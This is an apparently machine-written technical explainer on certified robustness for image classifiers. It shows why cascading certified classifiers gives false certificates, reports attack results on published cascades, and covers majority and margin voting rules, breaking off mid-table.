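# Voting, fallback labels and abstention in ensembles of certified classifiers

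## What does a certified classifier return, and when is its certificate sound?

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. The most accurate image classifiers are neural networks, and in many of them a change to the photograph too small for a viewer to notice can change the label. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that these perturbations take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so a classifier can do well on randomly noisy photographs and still fail when someone searches for a perturbation that changes the label. Many defences that withstood the attacks known at the time later failed against stronger attacks.

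A certified classifier returns a label and one bit, the certificate. A certificate of 1 is a guarantee that no change to the input up to a stated size can alter the label. An ensemble combines several classifiers, called its members, into one. If the members are certified classifiers, the ensemble needs a rule for combining their labels and certificates into a single label and a single certificate, which should be as reliable as the members' certificates.

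Three members of an ensemble might disagree about a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Member A returns "cat" with certificate 1, member B returns "dog" with certificate 1, and member C returns "dog" with certificate 0. "Dog" has two of the three votes, but the two certified members disagree. A popular rule, the cascade, queries the members in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer, which here is A's "cat". The ensemble could also return "dog" or no label. Whether any of these answers may carry a certificate of 1 depends on what the certificates of A and B guarantee, and on what C might return if the photograph changed slightly.

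### The perturbation ball and the pair of label and bit

For a computer the photograph is a list x of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A norm, written ‖·‖, measures how far apart two such lists are. The max-norm is the largest change in any single number. The 2-norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x contains every input x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Papers often give radii in 255ths because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A max-norm radius of 2/255 lets every value in the image change by up to two steps. A 2-norm radius of 36/255, about 0.141, limits the combined change across the whole image. It allows one value to change by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values to change by about two thirds of a step each.

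Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, supply the definitions on which the rest depends. A classifier F is locally robust at x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: F(x′) = F(x).

Local robustness is a property of a classifier at one input. No classifier that uses more than one label is locally robust everywhere, since inputs next to the border between two labels always fail. A certified classifier maps each x to a pair (label, certificate), where the certificate is 0 or 1 and the norm and radius ε are fixed throughout. Brau and colleagues instead use "certificate" for a radius within which the label provably stays the same. The certificate defined here is 1 when that radius is at least ε.

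### How a certifier arrives at a 1

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) sorts existing methods into Lipschitz networks, relaxation-based methods and randomized smoothing. Interval bounds are the simplest relaxation.

A Lipschitz certificate is computed from the network's class scores, the highest of which determines the label. If the network has Lipschitz constant L in the 2-norm, moving the input by a distance δ moves the whole list of scores by at most Lδ. The margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, shrinks most when the top score falls and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, and it then shrinks by √2·Lδ. The label therefore cannot change within a distance of margin/(√2·L), which is the central theorem of Brau and colleagues' tutorial. For example, if L = 1, the score for "cat" is 1.30 and the next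 best, for "dog", is 1.00, then the radius is 0.30/1.414, or about 0.212. At radius 36/255, or about 0.141, the certificate is therefore 1. With a margin of 0.15, the radius would be 0.106 and the certificate 0. The calculation takes one ordinary evaluation of the network, but it needs a known and small L, and a large margin alone does not guarantee a large radius. On one CIFAR-10 image that Brau and colleagues examine, an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network built to have L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

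Interval bounds cover every input in the ball. Each input number becomes an interval, and each layer turns intervals into wider intervals, until every score has a lower and an upper bound. For a linear layer with weights W, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule that the new box is centred at W·x and extends by |W|·ε in each direction (the paper prints |W|·ε as the edge length, but the edge length is twice that). In a toy network with two inputs, 0.6 and 0.4, "cat" scores 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.6 and "dog" scores x₁ + x₂ = 1.0. With a max-norm radius of 0.1, the cat score can move by (2 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.3 and the dog score by (1 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.2. "Cat" therefore scores at least 1.3 and "dog" at most 1.2, so the certificate is 1.

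Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier without changing the network. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. If that label has probability at least p under the noise, and p is above one half, the smoothed label is constant within a 2-norm radius of σΦ⁻¹(p) around the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, which is enough for a 1 at radius 36/255 (about 0.141). With p = 0.7, the radius is 0.131, which is slightly too small. Nobody can compute p exactly for a real network, so the program runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and derives a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen confidence. If the bound does not exceed one half, the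 standard procedure returns no label. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and anything that relies on it may fail if the estimate was wrong.

All members of an ensemble need certificates for the same ball before their bits are comparable, so the choice of norm matters when members are mixed. A certificate for one ball also holds for any ball inside it, but it does not cover points outside. The max-norm ball of radius 2/255 has corners at a 2-norm distance of √3072 × 2/255, or about 0.43, so a certified 2-norm radius of 0.141 is too small to cover it, at least by this conversion.

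### A 0 is not a finding of fragility

If we increase the radius in the toy network from 0.1 to 0.2, the interval method gives a lower bound of 1.0 for the cat score and an upper bound of 1.4 for the dog score. The intervals overlap, so the certificate is 0. But the cat score exceeds the dog score by exactly x₁, which stays between 0.4 and 0.8, so "cat" wins at every point of the ball. The interval method fails to certify this because it does not account for the two scores rising and falling together.

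A certifier is incomplete if it sometimes returns 0 where the label is locally robust. A complete verifier would settle every case, but for common networks built from ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) the problem is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of complete verifiers grows exponentially. In practice they run with a time limit, and a timeout also counts as 0.

A certified classifier can return a 0 even where its prediction is probably robust. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains a "teacher" network on adversarial examples, without trying to make it certifiable. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, failed to change the teacher's correct answer on 72.41% of CIFAR-10 test images at a max-norm radius of 2/255. A state-of-the-art verifier tried the teacher on ten images with a limit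 of 1,000 seconds and certified none of them. Ten images is a small sample, but it would be odd if the teacher were fragile on all ten and AutoAttack had missed it.

### Soundness

A certified classifier is sound if its label is locally robust at every input x where its certificate is 1. Soundness requires nothing at inputs where the certificate is 0, so a classifier whose certificate is always 0 is sound but useless, since it never certifies a label.

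Mangal and colleagues point out that a classifier is unsound if x receives ("cat", 1) and some x′ in the ball around x receives ("dog", 0). It doesn't matter that x′ itself is uncertified, because the guarantee at x covers x′. Soundness is also defined over all possible inputs, not just a test set. A classifier whose certificates are right on ten thousand test images may still be unsound at inputs between them, and attackers look for those inputs.

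Even when a certification method is proved sound, the program that implements it may not be. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that earlier implementations of Lipschitz certificates were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. One cause is power iteration, which estimates how much a layer can stretch its input. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops early, L is too small and the radius too large. Suppose the true L is 1 and the estimate is 0.8. An input with a margin of 0.18 has a provable radius of 0.127, but the program computes 0.159 and so wrongly returns a 1 at radius 0.141. Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a machine check the proof against the code itself. Everything that follows assumes sound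 members, which in practice depends on their software as well as the mathematics.

### Four ways to count successes

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that receive the right label. Certified accuracy is the share that receive the right label together with certificate 1. For k test inputs xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, it is the number of i for which the classifier returns exactly (yᵢ, 1), divided by k. True robust accuracy is the share on which the label is right and locally robust, whether or not anyone can prove it, and it is usually out of reach. Empirical robust accuracy stands in for it: the share of test inputs on which the label is right and a given attack fails to change it. An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so this figure is an upper bound. For a sound classifier the order is always

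certified ≤ true robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ clean.

Without soundness, certified accuracy is no longer a lower bound on robust accuracy. A classifier that returns a certificate of 1 on every input has a certified accuracy equal to its clean accuracy, which doesn't measure robustness. If certified accuracy exceeds empirical robust accuracy on the same inputs and at the same radius, some certificates are false.

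Melis and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 show the chain at work.

| Network and max-norm radius | Clean | Empirical (AutoAttack) | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The student's true robust accuracy at 2/255 on this test set must lie between 65.08% and 68.39%, while the teacher's could lie almost anywhere between zero and 72.41%. In exchange for its certificates, the student lost more than nine points of clean accuracy at the smaller radius and almost twenty at the larger.

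An ensemble should be compared with a strong single model, and single models have become quite good. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports 73.2% certified and 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in the 2-norm at radius 36/255, for one Lipschitz network trained on the standard data. A larger version, trained with additional images from a generative model, reaches 81.7% certified and 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy falls to 68.6% at twice the radius and 55.8% at three times. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Melis and colleagues, who use balls of a different shape.

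### A certificate concerns constancy, not correctness

In the opening example, A returned ("cat", 1) and B returned ("dog", 1). Both certificates can be sound even though at least one of the labels is wrong, because each bit concerns only its own classifier. A's bit guarantees that A returns "cat" throughout the ball, and B's bit does the same for B and "dog". Brau and colleagues note that a network that is confidently wrong at x and has a certificate there will remain confidently wrong in the whole neighbourhood. To certify correctness, a program would need the true label at the moment of prediction, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

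Attackers can alter an image so that a certified classifier gives it both a wrong label and a large certified radius. Vo, Haq and colleagues reported this in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (AAAI 2026), using perturbations too slight to notice on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. The radius was sometimes larger than that of the unaltered photograph. They state that the certificates remain valid, despite the paper's title, but advise caution about reading a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

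An argument derived here shows how both things can be true. Suppose one sound classifier certifies x with label a and radius R, and z with a different label b and radius R′. If x and z were at most R + R′ apart, some point on the line between them would lie in both balls and have both labels, which is impossible. So x and z are more than R + R′ apart, and the altered photographs must lie outside the certified balls of the originals (up to the small error probability of smoothing, which all the attacked defences used). Many changes that people don't notice are too large in the 2-norm to fit inside a ball of certifiable size.

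In an ensemble, a member's certificate guarantees how that member will behave near the input, but it is not evidence that the member's label should be chosen when members disagree.

### Rules that use only the members' answers

Mangal and colleagues call a way of combining members "query-access" if the ensemble's answer at x is a fixed function G of the members' pairs at x:

ensemble(x) = G(F₁(x), F₂(x), …, F_N(x)), with each Fᵢ(x) a pair (label, certificate).

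The same G must serve for every x, and it receives no scores, weights or answers at neighbouring inputs. This rules out several well-known ensembles, such as those that average the members' scores and then run interval bounds through the combined network, or that apply randomized smoothing to the average and so must evaluate every member on many noisy copies of the input. The restriction makes the ensemble modular, so one member can be a Lipschitz network and another a decision tree with its own certifier, without any change to the rule. A rule is soundness-preserving if it yields a sound ensemble for every choice of sound members.

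The ensemble's bit at x has to cover the ensemble's label at every x′ in the ball, but G at x receives only the members' answers at x. Judging soundness therefore requires knowing which answers a member can return at x′, given its answer at x. To prove that a certain voting rule is sound, Mangal and colleagues use the fact that only members without a certificate at x can change their label. The full table, derived here from the definitions, is slightly stronger than this fact. In the table, a is the label that a sound member returns at x, and b is any other label.

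| Answer at x | Possible answers at x′ in the ball | Impossible at x′ |
|---|---|---|
| (a, 1) | (a, 1), (a, 0) | (b, 1), (b, 0) |
| (a, 0) | (a, 1), (a, 0), (b, 0) | (b, 1) |

The row for (a, 1) follows from soundness. The member's certificate at x is 1, so its label is a at every point of the ball around x, including x′. Its certificate at x′ may still be 0, because part of the ball around x′ lies outside the ball around x, and the label may change there.

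The row for (a, 0) relies on the symmetry of distance. Suppose the member returned (b, 1) at x′, with b ≠ a. By soundness at x′, every input within ε of x′ has label b. This includes x, since ‖x − x′‖ = ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, which contradicts x having label a. An uncertified member can therefore change its label within the ball, or gain a certificate for the label it already has, but it cannot return a different label with a certificate. More generally, if a member is certified for "dog" anywhere in the ball, it returns "dog" at the centre. This half of the table needs soundness at x′, which a test set is unlikely to contain, so the definition must cover all inputs.

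For example, suppose a member on the number line returns "cat" below 0 and "dog" from 0 upwards, with ε = 1 and a perfect certifier. Then "dog" has certificate 1 from 1 upwards, and "cat" has certificate 1 below −1. At 1.5 the answer is ("dog", 1), and moving to 0.8 changes it to ("dog", 0). At 0.5 the answer is ("dog", 0). The ball around 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so it contains points with ("dog", 1) and points with ("cat", 0), but none with ("cat", 1), because those all lie below −1.

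The list of possible answers cannot be shortened without knowing more about the members, because a sound member can produce each entry. For a fixed x and another point x′ in its ball, a member that returns a everywhere, with certificate 1 at either, both or neither of these points and 0 elsewhere, is sound. This covers every entry in which the label stays the same. A member that returns b at x′ and a everywhere else, always with certificate 0, is also sound and covers the change from (a, 0) to (b, 0). Each member can be chosen separately, so any combination of permitted changes can occur at the same x′ for some set of sound members, and a soundness-preserving rule must give a sound result for every such combination.

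For the example's original photograph, A returns "cat" and B returns "dog" throughout the ball, though either may lose its certificate. C may switch from "dog" to "cat", but only with certificate 0. The vote is then two to one for "dog" at x and two to one for "cat" at x′, so a rule that returns the majority label must give it certificate 0 here.

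## Why is it unsafe to return the first certified member's answer?

### A cascade trained on leftovers

Wong et al. (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, trained several networks in sequence, as a cascade, because training for certificates left part of each network unused. Their method minimises the worst loss that a linear-programming relaxation allows anywhere in the perturbation ball. This acts as a penalty on the weights, and it typically shrank many weights and filters to exactly zero. The first member of the cascade trains on the whole training set, and each later member trains only on the images that no earlier member could certify.

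A new image takes the same route until a member certifies it. If none does, the pseudocode in the paper returns "no certificate" instead of a label. Mangal and colleagues instead define the cascade to return the last member's label with certificate 0. Wong and colleagues' program seems to have done the same at least some of the time, because several of their cascades gave correct answers without a certificate.

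They tested the cascades on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their "robust error" is 100% minus certified accuracy, and their clean error is 100% minus clean accuracy. These are some of the gains they reported.

| Data, norm and radius | Network | Robust error, single model → cascade | Clean error, single model → cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, max-norm, 0.1 | Small | 4.99% → 3.13% | 1.37% → 3.13% |
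| MNIST, max-norm, 0.3 | Small | 43.10% → 33.64% | 14.87% → 33.64% |
| MNIST, 2-norm, 1.58 | Small | 56.32% → 25.34% | 13.11% → 20.93% |
| CIFAR-10, max-norm, 2/255 | Residual | 46.11% → 36.41% | 31.72% → 35.93% |
| CIFAR-10, max-norm, 8/255 | Residual | 78.22% → 70.95% | 71.33% → 70.77% |

In the first row the cascade's two errors are equal, so every correct answer on the test set came with a certificate, but clean error more than doubled. Wong and colleagues expected an increase, though at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 clean error fell slightly.

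The paper's headline results came from the cascades. They reached 3.1% robust error on MNIST at radius 0.1, where the best earlier bound was 5.8%, and 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where the best earlier bound was 80%. The paper's best single models reached 3.67% and 46.11%. These figures don't depend on the cascade and were already a large improvement on the earlier bounds.

The program computes a cascade's robust error by visiting each test image once and counting a success if the first certified member predicts the right label. It never checks what the cascade would return elsewhere in the ball. Each certificate may hold for the member that issued it, but to count towards the cascade's robust error, it must also hold for the cascade.

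### Two members and two nearby inputs

Mangal and colleagues use a counterexample with two members to prove that the cascade is not soundness-preserving. The version below replaces their symbols with "cat" and "dog".

| Input | First member | Second member | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | ("dog", 0) | ("cat", 1) | ("cat", 1) |
| x′, within ε of x | ("dog", 1) | ("cat", 0) | ("dog", 1) |

At x the first member has no certificate, so the cascade moves on to the second member and returns ("cat", 1). At x′ the first member has a certificate, so the cascade returns ("dog", 1). The cascade's certificate at x is therefore false, because it guarantees "cat" throughout the ball around x, which contains x′. Its certificate at x′ is also false, because x lies in the ball around x′.

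Both members' behavior is consistent with soundness. From x to x′, the first member keeps the label "dog" and gains a certificate, while the second keeps "cat" and loses its certificate. Mangal and colleagues don't specify the first member's label at x, but it has to be "dog" because that member certifies "dog" at the nearby point x′. The example would also work if the second member returned ("cat", 1) at x′, since the cascade would still stop at the first member.

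Two classifiers on the number line, derived here, produce this table. Both have perfect certifiers, with ε = 1. The first is the member from the earlier example, which switches from "cat" to "dog" at 0, so it certifies "cat" below −1 and "dog" from 1 upwards. The second switches at 2, so it certifies "cat" below 1 and "dog" from 3 upwards. The table shows their answers at x = 0.5 and x′ = 1.2.

The whole cascade is easy to work out:

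- Below −1, the first member certifies "cat".
- From −1 up to 1, the first member has no certificate and the second certifies "cat".
- From 1 upwards, the first member certifies "dog".

So the cascade switches from "cat" to "dog" at 1 and returns certificate 1 everywhere on the line, even right next to the border. No sound classifier with two labels can do that. The certificates at points from 0 up to 2 are all false. If we compared only certificates, the cascade would look better than either member, since each member leaves a stretch of length 2 uncertified.

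The cause is that the cascade's label depends on the members' certificates, which can change inside the ball even where the members' labels cannot.

Losing a certificate inside the ball is also quite ordinary, by an argument derived here. If a member returned certificate 1 at every point within ε of x, its label would be constant on the ball of radius ε around each of those points, and these balls together fill the ball of radius 2ε around x. So a member whose label changes somewhere between ε and 2ε away from x must lose its certificate at some point within ε of x, however good its certifier is. For example, the second member above changes its label 1.5 away from x = 0.5, and it has no certificate at points from 1 onwards. Mangal and colleagues instead propose a weighted vote, which takes its label from the members' labels alone.

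### Two ways to fail

Suppose the cascade returns ("cat", 1) at x and "dog" at some x′ in the ball. Its certificate at x′ is either 1 or 0, and the two cases work differently.

If the certificate at x′ is 1, the answer comes from a member that certifies "dog" there, and that member must already have returned "dog" at x. In the counterexample, this member comes before the one that certified "cat", and the cascade returns its answer because it gains a certificate. The member may also come later in the order, in which case the cascade returns its answer when no earlier member has a certificate. This can happen with the photograph from the opening example, where A returned ("cat", 1), B ("dog", 1) and C ("dog", 0). At some x′ the answers may be ("cat", 0), ("dog", 1) and ("dog", 0), and the cascade's answer changes from "cat" to "dog" because A lost its certificate.

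If the cascade's certificate at x′ is 0, no member certifies anything there and the cascade returns the last member's label. Its certificate at x can then be false even if all its members give x the same label. Say the first member returns ("cat", 1) at x and the last returns ("cat", 0). At x′ the first may return ("cat", 0) and the last ("dog", 0), so the cascade returns "dog". This can't happen if the last member also certifies "cat" at x, because its label then stays "cat" throughout the ball. With the ending in Wong and colleagues' pseudocode, the cascade would return no label at x′ instead of a wrong one, but it could still return a wrong label if a dissenting member gained a certificate there.

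### What happened to the released cascades under attack

The theorem shows that some cascades of sound members are unsound, but not whether a particular cascade is unsound or how many of its certificates are false. Wong and colleagues had published their trained networks, so Mangal and colleagues could attack the actual cascades. They attacked 15, each with two to seven members. Their attack searches the ball for a point where the members' certificates cause the cascade to use a member that predicts a different label.

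The figures below are shares of the test set. "Claimed" is the share of images that the cascade labels correctly with certificate 1, and the next column gives the cascade's empirical robust accuracy under the attack.

| Data and radius | Network | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, attacked | Attacked cascade below best member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Max-norm** | | | | | |
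| MNIST, 0.1 | Small (exact training) | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% | Yes |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Small | 94.94% | 96.07% | 17.51% | Yes |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Large | 95.55% | 96.27% | 13.27% | Yes |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Small | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% | Yes |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Large | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Small | 46.43% | 56.65% | 50.13% | No |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% | No |
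| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Small | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% | No |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Large | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.15% | No |
| **2-norm** | | | | | |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Small (exact training) | 43.52% | 75.58% | 43.46% | Yes |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Small | 43.34% | 74.66% | 45.73% | No |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Large | 43.96% | 74.50% | 35.81% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Small | 46.05% | 49.89% | 49.27% | No |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Large | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% | No |
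| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Residual | 51.65% | 58.65% | 56.68% | No |

(The released networks don't reproduce the 2018 figures exactly. For the small MNIST network at 0.1, the published robust error of 3.13% implies a certified accuracy of 96.87%, where Mangal and colleagues measured 96.07%.)

In all 15 rows the attacked figure is below the claimed one, so all of these cascades issue false certificates. In the first row, the attack found an adversarial example for 88.71% of the images that the cascade had labelled correctly with certificate 1. In the mildest case, the large CIFAR-10 network at 36/255, it found one for 2.70% of such images, or about 160 if the test set is the usual 10,000 images.

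In the first row, the best member alone has a certified accuracy of 95.54%. Adding the other members raises the claimed figure by 0.79 points, but the true robust accuracy of the combination is at most 11.17%. The best member's label is as stable as before, but the cascade no longer always uses it.

Mangal and colleagues say in their introduction that the cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always" lower than the best member's certified accuracy. This is true in only 7 of the 15 rows of their table, all of them MNIST, and in one of those the gap is 0.06 points. The sentence is still in the published ICLR version. Elsewhere in the paper they write "often", which fits the numbers better.

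The comparison is conclusive in the 7 MNIST rows, because an upper bound on the cascade's true robust accuracy lies below a lower bound on the best member's. In the other 8 rows the upper bound lies above the lower bound, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. For the large CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, for example, the cascade's true robust accuracy is at most 58.15%, and the best member's is between 52.65% and its clean accuracy of 67.70%. Attacking the best member with the same budget would have narrowed that range, but Mangal and colleagues give no attack results for single members.

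A better attack might lower the cascade's results further. The attack in the table uses a faster substitute for the members' certifiers. When Mangal and colleagues ran the actual certifiers inside the attack, which took about 70 times as long, the small MNIST cascade's result at radius 0.3 fell from 7.67% to 4.93%. On a CIFAR-10 cascade, the two versions of the attack gave results within a percentage point of each other, so a better attack may make less difference there. Whichever attack is used, the single network has a guaranteed 52.65%, while the cascade's certificates provide no valid figure.

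### Does training on leftovers explain the collapse on MNIST?

The attack overturned between 41% and 89% of the cascades' certified correct answers on MNIST, but only between 3% and 18% on CIFAR-10. The training procedure probably explains the higher MNIST rates. At radius 0.1, the first MNIST member certifies about 95% of digits, so the second trains on roughly one digit in twenty and the later members on fewer still. Their training data contains almost no ordinary 3s, for example, so there is no reason to expect them to label one correctly. Normally the first member certifies an ordinary 3 and the later members never receive it, but an attacker who removes that certificate sends it on to them.

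Some evidence suggests that the later members are this bad. When all six members of the first cascade in the table vote with equal weight, they label 61.68% of clean digits correctly, while the best member alone labels 98.96% correctly. So on a large share of digits, several members are wrong even without an attack.

But this can't be the whole explanation. At radius 0.3, the small MNIST network certifies only 56% of digits, which leaves the second member far more to train on, yet the attack still overturned 88.87% of the certified correct answers. The small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 certifies 46% of images, which leaves a similar share, but the attack overturned 11.51%. Equal voting also lowers that CIFAR-10 ensemble's clean accuracy by 20 points, so its members disagree a lot too.

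The size of the MNIST balls relative to the distance between classes doesn't explain the difference either. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) gives the separation between differently labelled training images as about 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10. By that measure, the radii of 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 are 14% and 15% of the separation, yet the attack overturned 82% to 89% of the certified correct answers on MNIST and 16% to 18% on CIFAR-10.

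The direct test would be to attack cascades whose members all trained on the full data. Mangal and colleagues trained such cascades, each with three members that differ only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. On MNIST at radius 0.1, one of these cascades has a claimed certified accuracy of 97.07%, against 95.61% for its best member, and a clean accuracy of 99.14%, against 99.02%. Clean accuracy no longer drops, which suggests that the earlier drop came from training on the leftovers and not from the cascade rule. The comparison doesn't include these cascades' accuracy under attack. It would probably collapse much less, since members trained on the same data should rarely disagree on an ordinary digit. Their certificates would still carry no guarantee, because the failure through the last member can happen even when the members agree at x.

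### Several verifiers for one network

Maleki and colleagues' own proposal is also a cascade, and it is sound. It has one network and several verifiers, programs that try to prove that the network's label is constant in the ball. The verifiers run one at a time, from least to most computationally intensive. Once one succeeds, the input gets certificate 1 and the rest don't run.

The cascade is sound. If the certificate at x is 1, some verifier has proved that the network's label is constant throughout the ball. The cascade returns that label at every point in the ball, even where no verifier succeeds. Certificates may still vary within the ball, but they no longer determine the label. In ensemble terms, all members give the same label at any given input, so it doesn't matter which one answers.

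The cascade therefore certifies every input that at least one verifier certifies. Maleki and colleagues state this as a theorem and conclude that the cascade certifies at least as many inputs as its best verifier. Its total running time is the first verifier's time on all inputs, plus the second's time on the inputs that remain, and so on.

The experiment used two small MNIST networks with 500 hidden units each. The fast verifier uses linear programming (LP), and the slow one uses semidefinite programming (SDP), a tighter relaxation that takes hours per image. One network was trained with an SDP-based penalty and the other with an LP-based method. The last column shows the share of inputs on which a standard gradient-based attack succeeded.

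| Network and max-norm radius | LP alone | SDP alone | Cascade | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-trained, 0.1 | 42% | 88% | 88% | 10% |
| SDP-trained, 0.15 | 14% | 84% | 84% | 16% |
| SDP-trained, 0.2 | 14% | 66% | 68% | 28% |
| SDP-trained, 0.25 | 14% | 22% | 36% | 58% |
| LP-trained, 0.1 | 82% | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| LP-trained, 0.15 | 80% | 84% | 84% | 12% |
| LP-trained, 0.2 | 78% | 66% | 82% | 16% |
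| LP-trained, 0.25 | 78% | 22% | 78% | 22% |

The certified share and the attack's success rate never add up to more than 100%, as soundness requires. In three rows they add up to exactly 100%, so every input is either certified or successfully attacked. By contrast, the first MNIST cascade of Wong and colleagues certifies 96.33% of images, but attacks succeed on about 85%, so many images are both certified and successfully attacked.

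In the row for the SDP-trained network at 0.25, the cascade's 36% is exactly 22% plus 14%, so the two verifiers had no certified input in common. This is odd, because a tighter relaxation should certify everything that a looser one does. Maleki and colleagues attribute this to the SDP solver often failing to converge, with each failure counted as a 0. If that is right, the cascade's extra certificates come partly from working around an unreliable solver.

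At radius 0.1, the SDP verifier alone takes 329 minutes per input. The cascade reduces this to 191 minutes for the SDP-trained network and 59 for the LP-trained one. Both figures equal the SDP time multiplied by the share of inputs that LP left uncertified, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured. A refinement starts the SDP verifier with few constraints and adds more only when needed. A faster variant, which also skips constraints that barely change the result, reduces the times to 111 and 35 minutes. Without skipping, the refinement can be slower than SDP alone. At radius 0.25 on the SDP-trained network, it took 177 minutes, compared with 156 for SDP alone.

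These numbers may be unreliable, because the SDP results are identical for the two networks at all four radii, in both certified share and running time to the hundredth of a minute. Two differently trained networks are very unlikely to match this closely, so the same measurements probably appear in both columns. The soundness argument doesn't depend on these numbers.

Using several verifiers cannot make the network more robust. They can only replace a 0 with a 1 where the label was already constant in the ball. Wong and colleagues added networks to certify inputs that the first network could not, and some of those inputs lie too close to that network's decision boundary for any verifier to help.

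## How many members must agree before a label can be certified?

A vote avoids the cascade's failure because its label depends only on the members' labels. Each member votes for the label it predicts, whether or not it certifies that label, and the ensemble returns the label with the most votes. The certificates only determine whether the ensemble marks that label as certified (1) or not (0).

### More than half of all members

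The simplest safe rule gives label y certificate 1 if more than half of all members return (y, 1). Members that are uncertified or certified for another label still count towards the total, so an ensemble of five always needs three certified votes for the same label. The proof takes three lines, where the members are sound and x′ is any input in the ball around x:

1. More than half of the members return (y, 1) at x, so the ensemble returns y at x.
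2. By soundness, each of these members also returns y at x′, though perhaps with certificate 0.
3. More than half of the members therefore return y at x′, so the ensemble returns y there too.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2023) published this rule for adversarial patches in *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*. A patch is a small square, anywhere in the image, whose pixels the attacker may change freely. The same proof works for patches and norm balls because it does not depend on the shape of the set of permitted changes. Mangal and colleagues also count certified votes, but they state their rule in terms of permutations of the members.

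A threshold of half the members or fewer doesn't work, because the members outside the certified group can outvote or tie it. Suppose A and B return ("dog", 1) and C, D and E return ("dog", 0). The vote is unanimous, and a threshold of two would certify "dog". But at some x′ in the ball, C, D and E may all return "cat" and win by three votes to two. If the ensemble has only A, B, C and D, the vote at x′ may be tied at two each, and "cat" wins if ties are broken alphabetically.

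A low threshold creates a second problem if the ensemble returns whichever label reaches it. Suppose A and B certify "cat" at x, while C and D return "dog" without certificates. At x′, C and D may certify "dog" while A and B certify nothing. With a threshold of two, the ensemble would then certify "cat" at x and "dog" at x′, which is the cascade's failure with pairs in place of single members. Requiring more than half of the members to agree prevents this, because any two majorities share a member, and a sound member cannot certify "cat" at x and "dog" at x′.

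### The margin rule

The majority rule allows for all the remaining members voting for the same rival label, but some of them may be unable to. A member that certifies "truck" at x returns "truck" throughout the ball, so it can never help "cat" beat "dog" there. The weighted voting rule of Mangal and colleagues takes this into account.

Each member has a fixed weight of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble returns the label with the largest total weight, whatever the certificates. Write C_y for the total weight of the members that return (y, 1), and U for the total weight of all members with certificate 0, whatever their labels. The ensemble's certificate for y is 1 if

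C_y > U + C_j for every rival label j.

We compare y with one rival at a time, so the right-hand side never includes the certified weight of two rivals. U includes uncertified votes for y, because those votes can change to another label. With equal weights, we can count members instead of adding weights.

To prove that the rule is sound, take any x′ in the ball and any rival j. Every member that certified y at x still returns y at x′, so y has a weight of at least C_y there. The most that j can have is its own certified weight C_j plus all the uncertified weight U, because the members certified for other labels cannot switch to j. Therefore

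weight of y at x′ ≥ C_y > U + C_j ≥ weight of j at x′.

This holds for every rival, so y wins at x′. Since x is in its own ball, y also wins at x. The proof needs the members' soundness only at x.

The table applies both rules to small ensembles with equal weights. The ensemble's label is y, the rival labels are a, b and c, and the digit is the certificate.

| Members' answers | C_y | U | Largest C_j | Majority rule | Margin rule |
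|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1, y1, y0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y1, y1, y0, y0, y0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
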